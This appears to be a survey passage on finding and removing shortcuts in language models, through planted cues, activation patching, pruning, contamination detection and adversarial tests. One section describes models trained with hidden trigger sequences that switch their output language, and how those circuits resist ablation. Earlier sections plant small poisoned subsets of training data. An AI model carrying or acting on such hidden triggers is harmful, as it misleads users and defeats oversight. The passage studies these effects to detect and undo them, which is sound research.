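Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as the shortcut. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from IMDB film reviews in which they could replace one actor's name with another of the same gender. They inserted the name of an arbitrarily chosen "Good" actor, such as Tom Hanks, only into positive training reviews, and that of a "Bad" actor, such as Nicolas Cage, also chosen arbitrarily, only into negative ones. This changed 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%.

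They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer A for a negative review and B for a positive one, and tested it on about 10,000 reviews with three versions of the name. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four models with different pairs of actors.

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

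When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that mentioned the "Good" actor. With the names in 0.1% of the training reviews, or 24 reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two of the actor pairs and by less than one point for the other two.

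### Path patching, step by step

To find out how the name reaches the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching (replacing a unit's activation with its value from another input). Path patching also controls which later components receive the replacement. They applied it to 200 positive reviews containing the "Bad" actor:

1. Run the model on the review and record the difference between the logits of A and B.
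2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens, run the model again, and store the output of every component.
3. Return to the original review and run it a third time, but give one component its stored output from step 2. Let this replacement reach only the part of the model under study, and see how far the logit difference moves.

In the first round, the replacement went straight to the final output. Attention head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2, counting from zero) had the largest effect. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects, and no MLP layer had a significant direct effect. Eshuijs and colleagues call these three heads "label heads". Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output changed the logits more when the planted name was present.

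An attention head reads "values" from earlier tokens and adds a weighted mixture of them to the state at the current position. In the second round, the replacement could affect the answer only through the values that the label heads read. This time the MLP layers mattered, especially the first one. Most likely, early MLP layers add information about the actor at the position of the name, and the label heads later carry it to the last position, where it promotes A or B. The heads therefore push towards a label based on the name, regardless of the rest of the review.

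Eshuijs and colleagues tested this account by running the model on reviews with a random name while setting the circuit's activations to those the "Bad" actor's name would have produced. If the circuit carried the whole shortcut, this should have changed accuracy as much as inserting the actual name. On positive reviews, the name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the circuit alone lowered it by 11.0, or 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the circuit alone raised it by 11.4, or 69%. The rest of the effect must pass through parts of the model outside the circuit.

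The exact heads also vary, and two shortcuts of the same kind can rely mainly on different ones. When the team repeated the first round for all four actor pairs, head 11.2 was among the top three for the "Bad" actor in every pair except Morgan Freeman ("Good") and Adam Sandler ("Bad"). The top heads for Sandler were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6, and those for Freeman were 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2. Rarer names involved more components, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished them from random names. Shortcuts that a model learns from a few scattered examples may therefore be the hardest to locate.

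### Finding the cue and switching off the heads

The team also built a detection method, head-based token attribution (HTA), that doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. It selects the heads whose outputs change the difference between the label logits by more than a threshold. The score of token i is then:

HTA(i) = sum over selected heads of (attention paid to token i) × LD(x_i W_VO)

Here x_i is the running state at token i before the head's layer, W_VO is the matrix that turns this state into the head's potential output, and LD converts that output into a difference between the logits of A and B. If a head gives "Sandler" 60% of its attention, and would move the logit difference by 2 if it attended only to "Sandler", then "Sandler" gets a score of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from that head.

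HTA separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did when applied to the input words. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by removing words at random, ranked the names about as well as HTA but left a narrower gap between the two groups. In one review without a planted name, HTA gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", a known shortcut in film reviews, while LIME scored "vampire" highest. HTA's main weakness is that a token's state may contain information from everything before it. If a model uses the whole sentence and combines the information at the full stop, HTA will attribute the prediction to the full stop.

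Finally, Eshuijs and colleagues ablated the label heads in one model. Accuracy before and after was:

| Test reviews | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative | 31.6 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

Accuracy rose where the name was misleading, fell where it was helpful, and hardly changed on reviews with the original actor, as expected if suppression weakens the shortcut. The loss of a fixed preference for one label can't explain this, because accuracy with misleading names rose on both positive and negative reviews. The average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, although the "Good" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

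On reviews where the name agreed with the sentiment, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 82.1%. DSM pruning caused no such loss on its own benchmarks, so any shortcuts it removes probably come from the model's earlier training, as Ali and colleagues suppose. In ActorCorr, only 0.3% of test reviews contained planted names, so neither the shortcut nor its removal would have changed overall accuracy noticeably.

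The evidence covers one kind of shortcut in one small model from 2019. Eshuijs and colleagues report no comparison with random heads, and they warn that later heads can compensate for ablated ones. Other researchers have since used ActorCorr to test training methods meant to prevent shortcuts, for example in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026).

### Consequences for neuron searches

A search limited to neurons could not have found the label heads, because they are attention heads. Zhou, Feng and colleagues, in their work on biased labels, ranked neurons by their direct effect on the label logits. That ranking would not help here either, because the relevant MLP layers have almost no direct effect. Integrated gradients could still detect the indirect effect of early neurons.

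But removing those neurons may be a poor remedy, because a neuron that helps to identify Adam Sandler also helps the model answer questions about who starred in a film. The shortcut lies in how the later attention head uses that information. Eshuijs and colleagues patched whole MLP layers, so it is still unknown whether the information about an actor comes from a handful of neurons or from thousands. The neurons that Ali and colleagues pruned from layer 10 (of 32) in Llama 2 for SST-2 may likewise affect the answer mostly through later attention heads.

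Late attention also matters for at least one shortcut that nobody planted. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", for which a model may prefer "bird" to a correct answer. They then restricted attention in the later layers to the current token and the first token, which carries no useful content. The models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one more often, with the rate on negated prompts rising from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. The higher figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the starting layer that gave the best result on the same prompts. But guessing would give only 50%, so the models must have processed the negation correctly somewhere, and later attention interfered with it.

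Shortcuts sometimes depend more on MLPs than on attention heads. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that in Qwen models that had already memorized benchmark answers, patching MLPs recovered more accuracy than patching attention heads. A search for shortcuts should therefore include both.

### Training parts of a network on clean data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which parts of a network have to learn from biased data for a shortcut to form, whereas patching shows which components carry the shortcut in a trained model. They studied image classifiers and planted three kinds of cue: a handwritten digit in the corner of a photograph, matching the photograph's class; a link between bird species and background; and a link between hair colour and gender.

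Their method, counterfactual retraining, starts with two identical networks, each divided into six blocks of layers. At every training step, one network learns from clean images and the other from the same images with the cue added. The researchers then copy certain blocks from the clean network into the biased one. Those blocks never learn from biased data, while the rest of the network adapts to it. For a single block i, the contribution to "encoding" the shortcut is:

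encoding share = [error(all biased) − error(block i clean, rest biased)] / [error(all biased) − error(all clean)]

In the VGG-11 network, the digit shortcut raised the error rate on clean test images from 7.2% to 52.4%. Keeping the fourth block clean prevented 53% of that increase, or about 24 percentage points.

No single block accounted for the whole effect. The largest share in the digit experiment was 76%, in a different network. In three of the four networks, the shares added up to between 136% and 151%, which is possible because keeping any one of several blocks clean can disrupt the same shortcut. Listing the contributions of blocks or neurons separately can therefore misrepresent a mechanism that depends on several parts at once.

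Tsoy and Konstantinov also measured "forgetting", the loss of features that would be useful on clean data, by keeping some blocks from the biased network and training the rest on clean images. Most of the encoding happened in earlier blocks and most of the forgetting in later ones, though the gender cue was encoded later than the digit. Training only the final layer on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. The earlier layers evidently still contained much of the information needed for a better answer, which offers some support for the idea behind DSM pruning. But recovering that information required clean training data, and deleting units might not have the same effect.

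These results are only indirect evidence about language models. All four networks classified images, though one was a transformer. At least 15 in 16 of the biased training images carried the cue, compared with 0.3% of the film reviews. The blocks were also far larger than neurons. A shortcut that needs many layers to form may still pass through a few attention heads in the finished model, where ablation can block it. The study mainly gives a reason to doubt that pruning one layer will remove a shortcut completely.

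### Testing localisation methods against known answers

The cue in ActorCorr is known, but its location in the model is not, so Eshuijs and colleagues had to infer which heads were responsible. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) fixed the location in advance. They took sentences defining things that had become well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and trained existing models to memorise them. For each sentence, they chose a random 1% or 0.1% of the neurons and let training change only those neurons' output weights (w_out). They then tested whether localisation methods could find those neurons.

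In a second test, Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that each method linked to a passage the model had memorised in its original training. A good method should make the model forget that passage and no others. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
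| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random neurons | 1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

For the first column, the planted set was 1% of the neurons, and each method could name 1%. For the other two columns, the researchers removed 0.5% of neurons. Integrated gradients found only one in eight of the planted neurons, though this was far better than chance. Hard Concrete, which learns which neurons to switch off together, found almost three times as many. It also did more damage to the model's memory of other passages, perhaps because related passages share neurons. For example, removing the neurons for one postal address often made the model forget other addresses.

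Two other results bear directly on DSM pruning. One of the methods ranked neurons by the effect of deleting each one separately, which is at best what the DSM score measures. In GPT-2 XL, removing the top 0.5% on this ranking lowered performance on the target passage by 46.1 points, compared with 57.1 for Hard Concrete. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of single deletions don't reliably predict the effect of removing many neurons together. They also found that spreading a fixed number of removals over 47 layers erased more of a passage than concentrating them in any one layer, except for an early layer, where the removals also badly damaged other passages.

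Memorising a sentence is different from learning a shortcut, and a model free to use any neuron might store the sentence differently. Still, the experiment gives a rare estimate of how often integrated gradients finds the right neurons. It suggests that most of the top-ranked neurons could be the wrong ones even when removing them all has a clear effect.

In a newer test, the gap between changing behaviour and finding its source is even wider. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights, the only weights that group's data could change. They then applied three methods for making models forget information and checked whether each had changed the right weights. For email addresses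 in the smaller model, the best AUC was 0.515, barely better than chance. A version that was given the correct locations scored 0.915.

SimNPO, which had the best AUC of the three methods, made the model forget nearly as well as the version with the correct locations. But after further training on other people's details, the SimNPO model revealed more of the forgotten email addresses. The task was hard because nothing distinguishes a randomly chosen weight from the others, and SimNPO doesn't try to locate information. The result still shows that a method can suppress a behaviour while leaving much of its source in place.

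Boglioni and colleagues also explain why an attribution score can't serve as the standard of correctness. If one method chooses the "true" locations and another is tested against them, the test measures only whether the two methods agree. Changing a behaviour by intervening at one location doesn't prove that the behaviour is located there either, because, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues, the same change might have been possible elsewhere in the network. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) likewise reports, in research on units associated with false answers, that a method can select neurons that both predict and influence a behaviour, yet still fail stricter tests of whether the behaviour is located there.

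### Planted triggers in larger models

Other teams have trained larger language models to switch to another language when the input contains a trigger, a fixed sequence of tokens. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned triggers during their original training. Using activation patching, they found the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. About three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. Removing all the trigger heads would therefore probably interfere with ordinary language use, so the units that carry a planted cue may not be safe to delete.

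A unit that responds strongly to the cue does not necessarily affect the model's output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar triggers in models with one and eight billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states down into a larger set of simpler features. Some features in the attention and MLP layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the language switch. Ablating features of the running state sometimes stopped it. Pruning a neuron that fires only when a suspected cue is present may therefore not reduce the model's reliance on that cue.

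### When the model has nothing to fall back on

Removing a shortcut improves reasoning only if the model has also learned a better method. Chou and Hoang (2026, *When Data Imbalance Helps*) studied when very small transformers learn one. The models received five whole numbers and had to classify their sum as odd or even. In a fraction r of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. At r = 0.5, this shortcut was no better than guessing. The next table shows how many of 30 training runs ever reached 100% accuracy on a test where the shortcut was always wrong.

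| r | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 23 |

A stronger shortcut hurt the smaller model but helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate training and push a capable model towards the real rule. They describe their evidence for this mechanism as correlational.

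The one-layer models trained at r = 0.7 or above mostly kept relying on the shortcut, and their average accuracy on the test where it was always wrong stayed between 1% and 20%. Deleting the shortcut from such a model could raise this to about 50% by making it guess, so a gain on misleading examples is weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy clearly exceeds chance. The ActorCorr model's accuracy exceeded chance less clearly on negative reviews, where it rose from 31.6% to 61.8%, than on positive ones, where it reached 81.4%.

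A model may contain a sound component and still make mistakes. Chou and Hoang classed a head as "robust" if ablating it lowered accuracy both where the shortcut worked and where it failed, and if patching its activations between the two kinds of example preserved performance. Among one-layer models with two heads at r = 0.9, nine of the 30 runs developed a robust head, but only one of those reached 100% accuracy. Ablating the non-robust head in the other eight would directly test whether a shortcut was suppressing better reasoning.

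## Comparisons of contaminated and clean models

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions, a problem called data contamination. Like the planted actor names, contamination is easy to create on purpose, and researchers then know exactly which questions it affects. It differs from the spurious correlations discussed so far because a memorised answer applies to only one question, not to a pattern that many questions share. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for "shortcut neurons" that inflate the scores of contaminated models. DSM pruning aims to raise a model's accuracy, whereas this method aims to give a truer measure of its ability by lowering scores that contamination has inflated.

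### Scoring neurons with two models

The main experiments use GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. Zhu and colleagues mixed half of its test set (657 questions) with general instructions from the OpenOrca dataset to make 25,000 training examples, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the mixture. The mixture contained each test question once for some versions and five times for others, either in the original wording or as a GPT-4 paraphrase. They trained the clean versions on OpenOrca alone, or on OpenOrca plus either GSM8K's official training questions or problems from MATH, a harder benchmark.

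They then compared a contaminated model with a clean one. Let a_i(x | M) be the activation of neuron i in model M at the last token of question x. The comparative score is the root mean square of the difference over the benchmark D:

S_i = √( average over x in D of [a_i(x | contaminated) − a_i(x | clean)]² )

If a neuron's activations in the two models differ by 3 on one question and by −1 on another, its score is √((9 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.24. The score measures how much the neuron's activations differ between the models, but not whether the difference affects the answer.

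The causal score fills that gap with activation patching across models. While the fine-tuned model writes its solution, some of its neurons receive the activations they would have in the base model, meaning the original model before fine-tuning. For a set of neurons N, with a standing for accuracy on the benchmark:

C_N = [a(contaminated) − a_patched(contaminated)] + 1 − [a(clean) − a_patched(clean)]

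A set with no effect scores 1. If patching lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 74% and the clean model's from 20% to 19%, the score is 0.06 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.05. The stated aim is to leave the clean model alone, but a set also scores higher if patching it raises the clean model's accuracy.

Generating solutions for every neuron separately would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues tested groups of 512 adjacent neurons. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 neurons, or about 690 groups. Neighbouring neurons in a layer have no special relationship, so a group can get a high causal score because of a few of its members. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two scores into one ranking, so the final set could be about ten whole groups or neurons selected from many more.

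To choose how many neurons to include, the team patched increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones. With about 5,000 patched, the contaminated model's performance had fallen roughly to that of the clean model, which had hardly changed. Beyond 20,000, both models' performance declined. The 5,000 neurons make up 1.4% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B and 1.1% of those in Mistral 7B.

### Scores after patching

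The suppression step works one token at a time:

1. Run the base model on the question and the solution so far, and store the activations of the 5,000 neurons.
2. Run the model under test on the same text, with those activations in place of its own.
3. Add the token it produces to the solution and repeat.

The next table shows percent accuracy on the 657 questions before and after patching. The reference columns show accuracy without patching on problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, a newer dataset that Zhu and colleagues treat as uncontaminated.

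| Added in fine-tuning | Llama 2, reference | Llama 2, GSM8K | Mistral, reference | Mistral, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 16.7 | 18.5 → 18.5 | 31.8 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| Test questions, once | 26.7 | 40.5 → 27.0 | 35.2 | 58.5 → 42.0 |
| Test questions, five times | 23.7 | 80.0 → 30.2 | 39.5 | 88.7 → 45.6 |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 24.7 | 46.5 → 26.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 → 43.3 |
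| OpenOrca only | 21.0 | 20.2 → 21.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 → 43.0 |
| GSM8K training questions | 24.6 | 35.0 → 28.5 | 42.8 | 49.6 → 45.3 |
| MATH | 20.6 | 19.5 → 19.0 | 30.5 | 39.5 → 38.2 |

Before patching, the most contaminated Llama 2 model was 60 points above the OpenOrca control, and patching removed 50 of those points. In Mistral, it removed 43 of 46 points. Patching changed the controls by little more than a point.

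Patching the neurons found with GSM8K also lowered contaminated models' accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks. On MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, a Llama 2 model trained on the questions five times fell from 83.2% to 38.5%, while its OpenOrca control went from 32.0% to 33.6%. On MATH, the contaminated model fell from 29.6% to 12.8% and the control from 11.5% to 11.0%. The neurons therefore more likely belong to a general mechanism by which fine-tuned models produce memorised solutions. If each neuron stored the answers to particular GSM8K questions, patching it should not affect memorised MAWPS answers.

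Shortcut neurons found in one architecture do not carry over to others. Zhu and colleagues report that these neurons differ greatly between models, and they had to find a new set for Llama 3 8B. Patching that set lowered the score of the most contaminated version from 90.0% to 67.9%. The search takes about 78 hours on three A100 GPUs for each architecture.

### Does patching undo learning in general?

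Restoring the base model's activations might erase whatever fine-tuning taught, whether legitimate or not. The most worrying case is the Llama 2 model trained on GSM8K's official training questions. This training is legitimate, and the model's reference accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 16.7% for the base model. Yet patching lowered its GSM8K score from 35.0% to 28.5%.

Zhu and colleagues reply that this model had an unfair advantage because it had been trained on the benchmark's fixed format, which real users don't follow. The results partly support this claim. The model led the OpenOrca control by only 3.6 points on the reference problems but by 14.8 on GSM8K, and patching cut the GSM8K lead to 7.0. Much of the original lead was therefore specific to GSM8K, though it could include real skill at the kinds of problem in GSM8K. Rewriting the questions in an unfamiliar format would show how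 much of the lead depends on format.

Another way to look for general unlearning is to calculate the share of each model's gain over its base model that remains after patching. For the model in question, this share is (28.5 − 18.5)/(35.0 − 18.5) = 61%.

| Source of the gain | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training questions | 61% | 55% | 12% |
| Test questions, once | 39% | 11% | 27% |
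| Test questions, five times | 19% | 11% | 24% |

In the two older models, patching removed far more of the gain from test questions than of the gain from training questions. Llama 3 lost nearly all of its legitimate gain, but its reference score had risen only from 67.0% to 67.5%, so there was probably little new skill to preserve.

Models that had learned mathematics from other sources kept most of their gains after patching. Training on SVAMP, another set of word problems, raised Llama 2's MAWPS accuracy from 29.1% to 37.8%, and patching lowered it only to 37.0%. Zhu and colleagues also patched 19 models that other people had published. One of these, a version of Llama 2 called Metamath-reproduce-7b, fell from 64.0% to 59.0% on GSM8K, still about 40 points above the base model.

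The test for side effects is less precise. On MMLU, patching the GSM8K models changed accuracy by less than two points. On MAWPS, patching raised the OpenOrca control's accuracy from 23.2% to 28.6% and lowered the most contaminated model's from 29.2% to 25.5%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the control's unpatched MAWPS accuracy as 32.0%, so differences of this size may be noise.

### Agreement with reference tests

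As further evidence that patched scores reflect real ability, Zhu and colleagues report that these scores have rank correlations above 0.95 with scores on two reference tests. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests. For the 19 published models, the reference test is the mathematics part of MixEval, a benchmark built to resemble real user queries.

The correlation with MixEval, calculated from the published results, was already 0.92 before patching and rose to 0.97 afterward. Much of the improvement comes from one model, llamaRAGdrama, whose GSM8K score fell from 45.2% to 21.7%, much closer to its MixEval score of 15.5%. Patching also moved Fewshot-Metamath-OrcaVicuna-Mistral from fifth place to tenth, which is further from its MixEval rank of sixth.

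Across the Llama 2 and Mistral models that the team fine-tuned itself, patching raised the correlation from about 0.79 to 0.97. The high correlation is partly due to the gap between the two families, since every Mistral model beats every Llama 2 model on the reference test. Among the Mistral models alone, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.93, but among the Llama 2 models it fell from 0.88 to 0.80. Llama 2 models that had seen test questions also did somewhat better than the OpenOrca control on the reference problems, so their higher GSM8K scores were partly deserved.

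### Reruns by other teams

Two other teams have rerun shortcut neuron patching and got less favourable results. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tried it on models that had seen some MMLU questions three times. The table shows accuracy on those questions, and its last column shows the loss on unrelated material. To measure that loss, they contaminated a model on MMLU and tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and also did the reverse.

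| Model | Clean | Contaminated | Patched | Loss on unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1 | 89.2 | 38.0 | 12.9 and 15.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 90.5 | 41.6 | 20.7 and 25.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6 | 92.1 | 69.0 | 5.7 and 19.0 points |

Patching pushed two of the three models below their clean counterparts and seriously harmed performance elsewhere, which contradicts the finding of no significant side effects. However, Chai and colleagues were comparing patching with their own method, DeconIEP, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival method. DeconIEP slightly perturbs the model's input, and they reported that it lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by at most 4.1 points. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) tested DeconIEP on Llama 3.2 3B in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*. It lowered accuracy on leaked questions from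 60.6% to 42.7%, close to the clean model's 43.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on questions from the same benchmark that had not leaked, from 42.2% to 32.0%. These methods seem to do better when their inventors test them, so the true side effects of neuron patching may lie between the two reports.

The DeconIEP result also shows why a matching average is weak evidence that a patched model behaves like a clean one. Suppose a clean model solves one question 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. A patched model that solves the first 20% of the time and the second 90% has the same average, but is 40 points off on both. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, therefore sampled 50 solutions per question and compared the models one question at a time. They grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them, averaged the absolute gap within each group,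 and then averaged over the groups. Without the grouping, a patch that made the model fail every question would have a small average gap whenever the clean model solved few questions.

For Llama 2 on GSM8K, neuron patching reduced the gap between the average scores from 31.9 to 18.1 points, but it reduced the grouped gap only from 32.6 to 24.8. Most of the remaining error came from inflated scores that patching had left in place, and excessive suppression added little to it. For Pythia 12B, the grouped gap fell only from 21.3 to 20.3 points. LNE-blocking, an earlier method from the same group, had a gap of only 2.4 points in average accuracy but a grouped gap of 29.3.

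Hou and colleagues also trained their clean model on 660 questions from GSM8K's training set, so both models had been trained on the format. With this control, patching closed 43% of the average gap, compared with 83% for the most contaminated Llama 2 in the original study. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from removing a format advantage, although the two studies also differ in training and prompts.

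### Memorised answers in Qwen models

In these experiments, researchers added the test questions during fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5's original training data appears to have already included benchmark questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines why reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5 on established mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards seldom helped Llama. The paper attributes the difference to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data and proposes newly generated arithmetic problems as a clean test.

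Signs of memorisation can be misleading. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B restored a hidden word exactly in 43% to 70% of items from sentence-pair benchmarks, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word had to be one that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. On questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on the MinervaMath benchmark. Restoring layers 21 and 22 had smaller effects, and accuracy on questions that the model had always got right barely changed.

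This result supports a role for the middle layers but doesn't show that the memorised answers are stored only there. The model without any of the new training scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions, even though they had been selected because it failed them. The paper takes this as a sign of earlier contamination, but the model's answers may also simply vary between runs. The reset removed 12 of the 20 points that the new training had added. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests samples of 50 questions, so those 12 points may be only six questions. Replacing the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 with random values cut accuracy to 34%, so the original model also depends on these layers.

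The evidence for individual neurons is weaker. In each layer, the method picks ten neurons that are highly active and tend to promote tokens of the correct answer. Turning them down in layer 18 lowered accuracy on contaminated benchmarks by 3.8%, and turning them up raised it by 4.4%. These changes are small compared with the variation across the paper's grid of layers and scaling factors, where accuracy ranges from 35% to 57.5%.

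A more selective version first uses a classifier to judge from layer 19 whether a prompt looks memorised, and halves the strength of 50 neurons only if it does. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention turned 19 of the 128 correct answers into errors. It flagged just three of 330 questions from four newer benchmarks, so scores there stayed almost the same. The low flag rate is a good result for the classifier, but the stable scores are weak evidence about what the neurons do on new problems, because the intervention almost never ran. The model had answered all 128 MATH-500 questions correctly, so any disturbance could only lower its score. Halving 50 random neurons in the same layer would show how much of the drop is specific to the chosen ones.

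Llama and OLMo, which showed no sign of having memorised the benchmarks, lacked this pattern in their middle layers. Qwen3-8B did show signs of memorisation, but patching revealed no peak in its middle layers either. The location of memorised answers can evidently differ even between models from the same developer.

### Memorisation and arithmetic

Suppressing memorised text can also damage real skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited OLMo-2 7B by removing low-curvature directions from its MLP weights instead of removing whole neurons. A direction has low curvature if small changes along it hardly affect the model's average error over a large body of text. Such directions matter to only a few passages, so they are likely to hold memorised material.

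After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. It kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original until the last step, where it added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

A lower mathematics score after suppression can therefore mean that the model has lost some of its ability to calculate, not just its memorised answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the clean controls kept their GSM8K accuracy, which is evidence against a general loss of arithmetic. Checking where the patched models' written solutions go wrong would test this more directly.

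## Adversarial test sets and the removal of heuristic components

If a component carries a shortcut, removing it should raise accuracy on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers have built test sets full of such questions for two language tasks and used them to test BERT and similar models after removing parts of the network. Removing whatever a model doesn't need on ordinary data mostly makes it worse at these questions, but using an explicit signal about the shortcut to choose which weights to remove makes it somewhat better.

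### HANS and PAWS

HANS, on which BERT scored 0% when two nouns swapped places, tests for three rules that a model might use instead of the sentence's meaning. In each example below, a model that follows the rule will wrongly answer "entailment".

| Rule: the first sentence entails any... | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| sentence made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
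| unbroken stretch of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| complete clause within it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

In the MNLI training data, the second and third rules each give the right answer on about 95% of the pairs they apply to. To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates per rule, five where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50% overall, with 100% on the half where the rules work and 0% on the misleading half. Always answering "not entailed" also scores 50% overall but gets 100% on the misleading half, so a gain on that half alone doesn't establish better reasoning.

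*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applied the same idea to paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share all their words but mean different things. The dataset contains 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. Human raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The best models trained on existing data got less than 40% right. Adding PAWS examples to their training data raised this to 85%, so the models could learn the distinction but had seen too few examples that required it.

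### Finding the parts that BERT needs

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, asked whether a fine-tuned BERT contains separate subnetworks, some of which rely on shortcuts and some of which don't. They looked for subnetworks by learning a "mask", a list of which components to keep:

1. Fine-tune BERT on MNLI, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the component works normally, and at 0 its average output replaces its actual output.
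3. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent until the reduced model gives nearly the same answer probabilities as the full one and the desired share of components is gone.
4. Round each number to 0 or 1.

Step 3 minimises the following quantity, where KL measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, t is the share of components removed so far and s is the target share:

KL(full model, reduced model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

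Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep t close to s. The mask only has to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary data, and this objective neither rewards nor penalises shortcuts.

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search from 12 random starting points with a target of 50%. All 12 subnetworks scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs like the one about the sleeping actor ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The table compares two of these subnetworks with the full model.

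| | MNLI | Swapped nouns | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Subnetwork 5 | within 3 points | 19.5 | 50.2 |
| Subnetwork 8 | within 3 points | 41.4 | 18.0 |

(This BERT did far better on swapped nouns than the one McCoy and colleagues tested. Different training runs of the same model can vary widely on HANS, and accuracy there starts to rise long after MNLI accuracy has levelled off.)

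Subnetwork 5 beat the full model by 17 points on clauses after "if", so removing components can help with one kind of misleading pair. But it lost 67 points on swapped nouns, and its MNLI score reflected neither change. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the misleading pairs. Anyone who uses benchmark accuracy to choose what to remove, as Ali and colleagues did with DSM neurons, risks missing such failures.

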